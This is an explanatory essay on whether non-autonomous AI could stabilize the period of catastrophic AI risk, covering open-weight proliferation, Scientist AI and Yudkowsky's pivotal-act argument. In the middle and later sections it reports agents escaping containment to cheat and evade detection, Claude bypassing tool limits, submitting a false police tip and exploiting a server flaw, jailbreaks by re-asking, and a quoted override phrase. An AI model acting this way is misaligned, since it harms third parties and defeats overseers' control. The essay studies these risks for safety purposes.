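# How capable must AI be to stabilize a dangerous period without acting autonomously?

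## The dangerous period and what it would take to stabilize it

The dangerous period, or acute risk period, is the time when some actors could build or release an AI system able to cause a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents them from doing so. Someone might misuse the system to design a pandemic pathogen or disable power grids. The system might also cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers never intended, if they could no longer stop it. AI safety researchers use the concept to ask how the world, once such systems are possible, can reach a time when they no longer threaten it.

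Some of these researchers think that only a very powerful AI acting on its own could change the situation decisively. Others expect that weaker AI, which answers questions or works under human supervision, could provide enough defense, research and verification to make the period safe. Judging between these views requires knowing how much would be enough, which depends on how fast dangerous capabilities spread and how fast the risk has to come down.

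### Why one careful developer is not enough

Suppose the first company to build such a system guards it well, uses it only for good purposes and never loses control of it. Other developers are working on the same problem, and some months or years later one of them succeeds, then several. This spread of a capability from the first developer to others, including careless and hostile ones, is called proliferation. The first company's good conduct protects the world only during its lead time, the interval before the next developer succeeds.

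Something like this happened with computer hacking in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model able to build complete, sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Expecting other models to catch up, Anthropic limited the release to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that this head start had ended. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks unaided, as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run privately. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

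Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers might discount its account, but government testers found much the same with related models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop exploits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) occasionally met refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and got around them by asking again. Publishing the weights is also irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once other people have copies.

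Z.ai was not indifferent to the danger. As Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) recounts, the company warned in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. In the meantime it gave access only to selected security partners. So both developers saw the problem and both restricted access at first, but each chose for itself how long to wait, and an attacker needs only the less cautious of the two. (Defenders can use the downloaded model as well, which is why proliferation does not translate directly into harm.)

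Making one developer safe may reduce the total risk only slightly. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If the most careful developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to about 3.9 percent. To reduce the risk further, that developer has to make the other four safer or limit the damage when one of them fails.

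### How far behind the followers are

Nuclear weapons spread slowly by comparison. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States used two, and that even without spies it would have needed only another year or two. More than seventy years on, only nine states had such weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make. Training a leading AI model also takes scarce equipment, but a finished model can be copied without it.

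The best-documented measure of lead time in AI is the lag between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, and open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its own index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by Epoch AI researcher Barry, repeats it for hacking skill alone. AISI and CAISI ran their own tests, and CAISI's results also include a figure for DeepSeek, a second-tier Chinese developer.

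| Measured by | Model and ability | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model; general | about 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model; general | about 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3; hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro; hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | leading open-weight models, average since January; general | 4 |
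| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; general | about 8 |

These numbers may understate the true lead because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The lag also grows each day until the next release resets it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3.

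It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings by date, puts the gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which shows no trend. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 has since made part of that jump.

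Still, all these measurements come out in months, so they don't support a plan that needs the first developer to stay ahead of everyone else for five years. A lead of half a year might be long enough to plan around, at least for capabilities that spread the way hacking has.

How many people can run a model matters, as well as when a second developer builds one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If that held for a catastrophic capability, a handful of companies would have it for the first few months and a very large number of individuals would have it soon after, which is a different and much worse problem.

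### Delay, stabilization and permanent exit

People who say that a measure "buys safety" can mean delay, stabilization, or a permanent exit. Delay postpones the danger. If Anthropic holds back a model and rivals reach the same ability five months later, the world faces the same threat five months later. Stabilization lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe far enough, and for long enough, to keep the total risk small. It may need constant upkeep, as a treaty needs inspectors. A permanent exit leaves nobody able to cause the catastrophe, even if the inspections stop.

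Delay can lead to stabilization, but only if people use the time to reduce the danger. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are an example. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a few months, and if a software maker repairs a flaw in that time, GLM-5.3 cannot exploit it on updated machines. Finding a flaw does not reduce the danger unless someone also repairs it.

Bostrom gives the best-known account of why a civilization might need stabilizing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his view, we were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. If a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, since others would have found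 it independently, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass.

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn does contain such a ball. More exactly, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that almost guarantee civilization's devastation, unless the world "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is roughly the world as it stands. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few of them would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.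 Bostrom does not argue that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability opens when someone discovers a dangerous technique. It closes when protective technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when the world loses the ability to use the technique. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, but it can still be safe if it changes its institutions enough to keep the vulnerability from leading to a catastrophe. Bostrom calls this last case stabilized. In the broader sense, which concerns only how low the yearly risk goes and how long it stays there, either better technology or better institutions can stabilize the period.

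How drastic the institutional change must be depends on the technology. For a bomb that anyone could build from household materials, Bostrom thinks a general solution would require real-time surveillance of everybody, everywhere. A weapon that only a few large organizations can build requires much less, because someone has to watch only those organizations. The word "sufficiently" in the hypothesis covers this whole range, and AI could move from the second case to the first as the hardware requirement falls.

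The philosopher Toby Ord describes the end of the dangerous period by its result. In *The Precipice*, he uses the term existential security for "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". For Ord, an existential risk threatens extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia, which is a higher bar than Bostrom's 15 percent threshold. The risk need not reach zero. *What is existential security* explains that it must either keep trending downward indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable, because even a very small constant risk makes a catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time.

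### A simple model of the yearly risk

Ord's condition is easier to see with numbers. Let the yearly hazard h be the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. If h never changes, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

This example assumes an annual hazard of 5 percent, which is illustrative and not a forecast. The chance of surviving 20 years is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 64 percent. If the first developer's restraint removes all danger for two years and the hazard then returns to 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe over the same 20 years is still about 60 percent. If a defensive measure instead permanently halves the hazard to 2.5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40 percent over 20 years but reaches 64 percent by year 40. In this model, even a large one-time improvement mostly postpones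 catastrophe.

A hazard that keeps falling behaves quite differently. Let it start at 5 percent and halve every two years, so that it runs 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 percent and so on. The chance of survival is now the product of the separate yearly chances,

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…,

and the total chance of catastrophe comes to about 16 percent, however long one waits. Roughly 12 of those 16 points fall in the first four years. Protective work that is ready before the period begins therefore counts for a great deal: if the hazard starts at 2.5 percent and falls at the same rate, the total is about 8 percent. The speed of the fall matters just as much. With a halving every ten years instead of every two, the total is about 53 percent.

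A downward trend alone does not guarantee lasting safety. The yearly hazards have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the hazard is 5 percent in the first year, 5/2 percent in the second, 5/3 percent in the third and so on, it keeps falling, yet catastrophe is still certain eventually. But the cumulative probability of catastrophe would take more than 500,000 years to pass one half, so the distinction matters more to Ord's question about humanity's whole future than to planning for the next few decades.

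The model is simplified. Nobody knows h, and the years are not really independent, since a near miss might frighten governments into acting. Proliferation could also raise the hazard before anything lowers it. In the earlier example, the hazard rises from 1 percent to 4.9 percent as four followers join the first developer. With lags of a few months, that increase could take a year or two.

Even so, the model lets us define AI as capable enough for this purpose if people can use it to make the hazard fall soon and then keep it low. No single capability score measures that. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. How much harm such an AI can do depends partly on its skill and partly on how many days it takes to distribute a fix to people's computers.

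Three kinds of capacity could reduce the hazard. Defense, such as repairing software or detecting an outbreak early, makes an attack or accident less likely to grow into a catastrophe. Research into AI safety makes powerful systems less likely to go wrong, provided that the followers adopt the results as well as the leader. Verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, lets rivals hold back dangerous development without having to trust one another.

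## What counts as AI without autonomy

People call an AI system autonomous when it has its own goals, acts without asking anyone, works for days without being checked, or can reach the outside world. These properties often occur together, but a system can have one without the others. Whether AI without autonomy could provide enough defense, research and verification to reduce the danger depends on which of these properties it must lack.

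### Four parts of autonomy

An AI system has goals of its own if it behaves as though it were pursuing an outcome that nobody assigned to it. A chess program pursues checkmate, but its programmers gave it that aim. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), explains how unassigned goals could arise. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which reflects the goals of the people who wrote it. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If human raters give the scores, a model can do well by flattering them. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a model trained for one purpose may come to resist replacement. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" to describe observable behavior and makes no claim about consciousness.

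Approval concerns who decides on consequential actions, meaning those that are costly or hard to undo. A person can approve them one at a time or approve a narrow class of them in advance. How long a model works unattended is a separate matter. It may run for ten seconds or four days before anyone checks its work, whether or not it takes a consequential action in that time.

Access concerns what the system can affect. A model that only displays text affects the world through its readers. One that runs code on an isolated computer can change files there, and one with an internet connection can send messages, fill in forms or attack a server.

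LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, treats agency as depending on affordances (roughly, access), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. It wants to limit the first two while pursuing the third. Autonomy, as used here, does not include intelligence, but a more capable system can do more with the same access.

Developers can control three of the four parts fairly directly. They can cut off the AI's access, require human approval or stop a run after an hour. Goals are harder to control because they are encoded in the trained network, and nobody can yet identify them reliably. A safety plan that limits access and requires approval is therefore more reliable than one that depends on the AI having no goals.

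| Kind of AI | Consequential actions | Typical stretch of work | Access to the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering system | People take all of them | Seconds to minutes | Only through its answers |
| Other tool AI, such as a route planner or theorem prover | People take all of them | Seconds to days | Only through its results |
| Supervised agent | The AI takes them after people approve | Minutes to days | Whatever people grant it |
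| Autonomous agent | The AI decides and acts | Days or longer | Broad |

The table has no column for goals because goals would not distinguish one row from another. An autonomous agent might do only what its owner asked, while a question-answering system could in principle slant its answers toward an aim it acquired by accident in training.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

A model that writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, is tool AI because it returns a text and people decide what to do with it. No one has to trust the model, because the checker rejects any false step. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. Few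 other tasks have anything like this automatic check, and no program can certify, for example, that a plan for containing an epidemic will work.

The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents found the answer roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine calls the agents autonomous, and they were if judged by how long they worked. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, more than eight per second, so nobody could have approved each step.

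But the agents worked in isolation. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they could not submit anything to a live website or attack one. The researchers also intervened a good deal. They chose the problems and had some groups try to prove what others tried to disprove. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents over from other problems, showed them that solution and later passed useful ideas between groups. People then decided to publish the result.

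This was supervised AI, in which people steered the search and the agents carried it out. That description applies only while the agents stay isolated. Bengio writes that in other incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Ten thousand agents with a live connection and nobody reading their messages would be an autonomous system, even if the model were the same.

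A filter that blocks harmful actions within milliseconds also acts without approval for each block, since no person could review them in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects models trying to break out of a testing environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. People have approved the filter's rule in advance. Such a filter fits within supervised AI if it can do only a few things and its mistakes are easy to reverse, as when someone can restart a test that it ended wrongly. A filter able to disconnect a hospital's network would need stricter limits.

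If people always follow an AI planner's advice, their approval may not be a real check on it. Suppose a ministry asks an AI every morning where to send its inspectors, and officials carry out each plan without reading it. The inspectors go exactly where they would if the AI were in charge, even though it takes no action itself. Approving every plan doesn't prove that the officials are careless, because the plans may all be good. The ministry could find out by slipping in some plans with deliberate mistakes and counting how many get through. If most do, the planner is autonomous in practice, even though officials formally approve its plans.

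The last case is an actual failure. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that its model Claude had taken four kinds of unintended actions. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

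One incident shows how little autonomy such an action takes. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, when its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, so the model needed no goal of its own to do this, only live access and nobody checking the form before it was submitted.

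If Anthropic's assessment of its own product is right, the more serious cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year also show that an AI can do harm while pursuing exactly the goal that people assigned. In those incidents, Claude took offensive actions while working on hacking exercises. Researchers later edited one transcript to make the situation look more plainly real, and Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead. Yet Anthropic found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given, and sometimes tried to stop the task.

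In the link-shortening case, the fetching tool had limits on paper, so anyone listing the system's access would have understated it. Whether an AI counts as supervised depends on the limits that hold in practice. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Proposals for keeping AI a tool

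Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky agreed that an AI agent with general intelligence would be dangerous but thought it unnecessary to build one. LessWrong's *Tool AI* gives his example as Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user without driving the car. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then performs the action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

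Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that tool AI would have similar problems. A route has a simple aim, and the driver can judge the result. A plan to cure a disease could have thousands of side effects, and the program has to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it needs a good standard for what its users care about, and writing that standard is much the same problem as giving an agent the right goals. The objection is strongest when people can't check the plan themselves, which is when they would most want a superhuman planner.

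Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extends the idea from single programs to a whole economy of services, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. One service might design proteins, another translate, and another test software, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources and time. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system having long-range plans. People could then have superhuman ability at almost every task with no superhuman agent in charge. The proposal shows that general ability doesn't require an agent, but people could still choose to assemble one from the services.

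Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy and skill but can only drive. A chatbot may be able to answer questions on any subject, but it leaves action to its users. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems strong in one or two of these properties. He wants much stricter rules for systems strong in all three, because those could replace people in most work and escape human control. The weakness of this approach is that a general model already has generality and intelligence, and autonomy is easy to add. The same downloaded copy of a model such as GLM-5.3 can answer questions or run as an agent. Aguirre also proposes hard caps on the computing power used for AI, which would apply regardless of how a model is used.

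Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the same institute, defines tool AI in the 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish particular goals. By this definition, a self-driving car can be a tool even though nobody approves each turn, and the ministry's planner might not be one if the officials could no longer overrule it. Controllability seems closer to what matters for safety than Karnofsky's distinction between programs that act and programs that report. It is also harder to assess, because an inspector can see whether a system has an internet connection but has to find a way to show that people would stay in control of it.

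### How Scientist AI would work

The most developed current proposal is Bengio's Scientist AI, which aims for an AI that understands the world extremely well but has no preference about what happens in it. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany for this work, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The original design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio did not define the world model's scope explicitly, so it may have to cover human society and psychology as well as physics. In the 2026 version, the Explainer proposes explanations and the Predictor estimates the probability of those explanations and their consequences.

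The system keeps its uncertainty explicit by averaging over theories. Suppose two theories both fit what it knows about some proposed action. One has a probability of 80 percent and implies a 10 percent chance of harm. The other has a probability of 20 percent and implies a 90 percent chance. A system that adopted the likelier theory would report a risk of 10 percent. Averaging gives

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26,

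or 26 percent, and the difference could decide whether the action goes ahead. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Bengio thinks overconfidence is a safety problem as well as a scientific one.

In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training begins by sorting the data. Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that a certain person wrote certain words. If a webpage contains the sentence "Red is the best color", the system learns that someone wrote it. The Predictor weighs the evidence on whether a contested claim is true. This approach is meant to let the system learn from human writing by explaining it, without picking up the writers' habits of persuasion and self-protection. It might also protect against a common trick used on chatbots, in which a user types "ignore all previous instructions",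 because the system would treat this as one more thing that somebody wrote, though LawZero says this needs more study.

The Predictor then learns to assign probabilities that fit this fixed body of data. Training does not reward it for what happens after someone reads an answer, a condition LawZero calls consequence invariance. If a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030," the Predictor outputs only a number, such as 0.05.

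Ordinary code around the Predictor runs a safety check before releasing a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates the chance at 55 percent. The code then queries it for the probability of serious harm if the user sees that figure and if the user does not. The chance of harm after release is 30 percent, so the system withholds the answer.

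In the formal version, the system abstains when releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the risk of harm were 1 percent without an answer (a figure LawZero does not give) and 30 percent with one, answering would raise the odds from 1/99 to 30/70, or about 42-fold. The comparison matters because some harms are likely whatever the system does, and an absolute limit on risk would make it refuse harmless questions about them.

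The same check can act as a guardrail for other AI systems. For example, *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent controls so that one mistaken estimate does not determine the decision by itself.

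### What LawZero has established so far

LawZero's main result for 2026 is a mathematical safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the Predictors that training might produce and ask how likely it is to end with a dangerous one. They prove that, under stated conditions,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any level of fit, among random Predictors that fit the data equally well. C is the factor by which training could increase that share by accident. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

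R should be small because a hard, harmful project needs coordination. To steer people toward a catastrophe, a Predictor would have to understate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together, and very few random patterns of error do that. C should be small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful results. But both numbers in the example are invented, and the strength of the argument depends on how well real values can be justified. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

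The proof also covers only harms that take many coordinated errors, so it does not rule out harm from a single mistake, such as misjudging whether a laboratory technique is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, inputs designed to fool the system, and the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. Much of the design depends on the step that sorts facts from claims, but they set requirements for that step without giving a finished algorithm.

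LawZero researchers have disturbed the internal activity of several existing open language models, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise. The models could easily tell which sentence was affected, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers use the switching-off method during training, so a model might recognize when it is in training and behave differently then. That would weaken the evidence from good behavior in tests. This is a reason to want designs that don't depend on such evidence, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI is one.

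### Whether tools would lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools cannot compete with agents in the market, because a company that makes its AI wait for a person will be slower than one that doesn't. Gwern also thought agents would become more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and which line of thought to give more computing time.

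How much the wait for approval slows the work depends on the task. If an AI works for ten hours and a person then takes an hour to approve the result, removing the approval saves about 9 percent of the time. If the AI needs one minute and the person still takes an hour, removing it makes the job 61 times faster. Keeping people in charge barely slows research that waits months for a clinical trial. The delay is a problem when stopping a computer attack in progress, so rules that people approve in advance, like the one for Anthropic's filter, become important there.

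Gwern's point about intelligence is the stronger one, and the Navier–Stokes result partly confirms it. Thousands of agents, choosing their own next steps for days, solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They chose what to compute and what to read in a stored library, so OpenAI could let them do this without giving them access to anything outside. At least in mathematics, then, developers can get much of the benefit of agency by letting agents work unattended for long periods without outside access. However, developers have to use a model trained by trial and error, with whatever goals that training may have produced.

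Scientist AI avoids that training and faces Gwern's argument more directly. LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the same honesty supports both. The design could still need far more computing power than an ordinary agent to reach the same ability. Bengio and colleagues treat competitive performance as a separate question that rests on further assumptions. If Scientist AI cost ten times as much, most companies would presumably choose the agent unless a law or agreement stopped them.

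Protective work does not have to win in the market, however. A government can pay for a slower AI to search for vaccines or software flaws, just as it pays for fire brigades. The AI needs to be good enough at that job by the time the threat arrives. Competition still matters indirectly, because faster agents controlled by others may make the threat arrive sooner.

### Whether an adviser can steer its users

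A strong AI adviser could influence events without any power to act, through the people who trust it. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player, with no change to the program itself, once someone always plays the move it rates highest. If an AI adviser were much better at predicting people's reactions than they were at judging its advice, human approval would offer little protection.

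The best reply is that an agent's outputs are dangerous because training selected them for the results they bring about, even when people try to prevent those results. An honest predictor gives the same answer whatever people will do with it, setting aside cases where the answer itself changes the outcome. Its users may be harmed by following it blindly, but it isn't working against them. On this view, the program that rates chess moves aims at something, because "good" in chess means likely to win. The same is true of a planner that ranks actions by how well they achieve a goal, so the reply defends pure prediction better than it defends planning.

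Even pure prediction can go wrong if the predictor gains from being right. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the results correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. An AI scored on whether its published forecasts came true would have the same incentive. Scientist AI removes this incentive by training its Predictor on a fixed set of past data. Developers may add the observed effects of a forecast as ordinary data for a future training run, but they may not use them to choose between versions of the Predictor.

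That last condition would be hard for a business to keep, because companies normally drop products that customers dislike. If a company chose each new version of the Predictor by user preference, it would be selecting for pleasing answers, and over several versions it could recreate the flattery the design was meant to prevent. Outside auditors would have to inspect both the models and how the company chooses them.

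Some forecasts affect their own outcome. A bank can fail because everyone expects it to and depositors withdraw their money, yet survive if nobody expects it to fail. Either forecast would prove correct, so a forecaster cannot choose between them on honesty alone. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding code, under written criteria that people can audit. This seems right, but someone has to write those criteria, and they would have considerable political influence in a system that millions of people consult.

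A Predictor could also hold information that it does not state. AI safety researchers call the task of getting a model to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer in Scientist AI has to give its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor scores each of them, so a false but plausible story should produce inconsistencies that training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may hold information that it cannot express as statements. They argue that using such information to cause harm would still require the long series of coordinated errors that their proof shows to be unlikely.

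### Who would install the guardrail

Even if all of this works and LawZero produces an honest Predictor that stops nearly every harmful action submitted to it, the Predictor will protect only against agents whose developers have added it as a guardrail. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to attack a power grid will not add one.

In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a perfect guardrail on three of them would reduce the total annual risk from about 4.9 percent to about 2.0 percent. The remaining risk comes from the two developers who were unwilling to use one. To reduce it, people would have to make guardrails compulsory and check that they are in place, or use the Predictor for research and defenses that work against attackers who never installed a guardrail.

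## The argument that only a powerful autonomous system could be decisive

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) He argued that a harmless AI leaves everyone else free to build a harmful one, and that an AI strong enough to prevent this would be strong enough to cause the catastrophe itself. If he is right, AI that is safe because it is weak cannot stabilize the dangerous period, however many careful developers use it.

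### The premises

Yudkowsky spread the argument over eight numbered points and did not set it out formally. A reconstruction needs five premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a few years of the first developer becoming able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to do so too.
2. If only some of them hold back, the catastrophe comes later but still comes.
3. A weak, safe AI does not stop the others from building a dangerous one.
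4. Anything that would stop them takes great power, more than people have without AI.
5. No AI with that much power is passively safe, meaning safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm.
6. Therefore no AI too weak to be dangerous can stop them.

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as a single action after which nobody can build a catastrophic AI system. A pivotal weak act would be one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, and he concludes that none exist.

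The first three premises are meant to show that somebody has to perform a pivotal act, and the last two that weak AI cannot perform one. The conclusion could therefore be true without mattering much. If every country with advanced chips agreed to stop developing more powerful AI and kept its word, nobody would need a pivotal act, even if weak AI couldn't perform one.

Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors would have the capability two years after the leader. He noted that chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods. For hacking, open-weight models have followed closed ones within months, so two years may be too long an estimate. He allows one exception to the claim that restraint only delays the deadline. A complete, worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and AI software would remove it.

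Yudkowsky illustrates the claim about weak AI with a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Likewise, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

Yudkowsky argues that stopping the other AI developers takes great power. If people already knew how to do it, they could do it today. They can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. Those people would therefore have to rely on an AI to work out things they were nowhere near working out themselves.

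This leaves out an important case for weaker AI, in which people know how to do a job but can't do enough of it. Defenders already knew how to search critical software for flaws but lacked the skilled hours, which Mythos Preview supplied. An AI that does familiar work in enormous quantities gives its users power they didn't have before, even without superhuman planning. Repairing software doesn't stop a determined developer, and whether other work done at this scale could stop one is a separate question.

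Yudkowsky gives two reasons for claiming that nothing so powerful is passively safe. The first is that abilities generalize. Any method good enough to drive red cars will also drive blue ones, and an AI able to engineer a pivotal act could also engineer things that nobody wants. The second is that nobody can practice the act itself. A developer can let an AI fail at a small task a million times, but can't do the same with disabling the world's AI hardware, because everyone would notice the first failed attempt. Both the AI's skill and its good behavior therefore have to carry over from harmless training to a situation it has never met. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as its design actively keeps it from running out of control.

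Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), disputes the point about practice. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects early AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, with many people involved at first. If so, nobody has to train an AI on the whole pivotal task. It would have done each part many times, although the combination would still be new.

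The claim hardly depends on these reasons when the pivotal act is forcible, because an AI that can disable every rival's computers against the rival's will can do great harm, whatever it uses that ability for.

### What "burn all GPUs" measures

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. In the example, an AI creates microscopic machines that spread over the Earth to find and destroy these chips.

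He does not propose doing this. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of how much power a pivotal act would take. He thinks it would be needlessly difficult because the machines would have to navigate an extremely complicated open environment. But every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, so he picked one he could honestly disown when people objected.

Yudkowsky uses the example to test safety proposals, asking how each would help with a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever-sounding ideas then fail, either because the system they produce couldn't do anything so powerful or because the method wouldn't keep such a system under control. His example of a weak use of AI is setting GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which would be nice to have but would not stop a careless laboratory.

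The example of burning all GPUs can't establish the minimum capability an AI would need, because it is an overestimate. Even if no weak AI could burn all GPUs, some easier act might still be enough, and a weak AI might manage that one. Yudkowsky says the overestimate is mild, but he doesn't describe the easier act he has in mind, so readers can't judge how mild it is.

### The version from 2017

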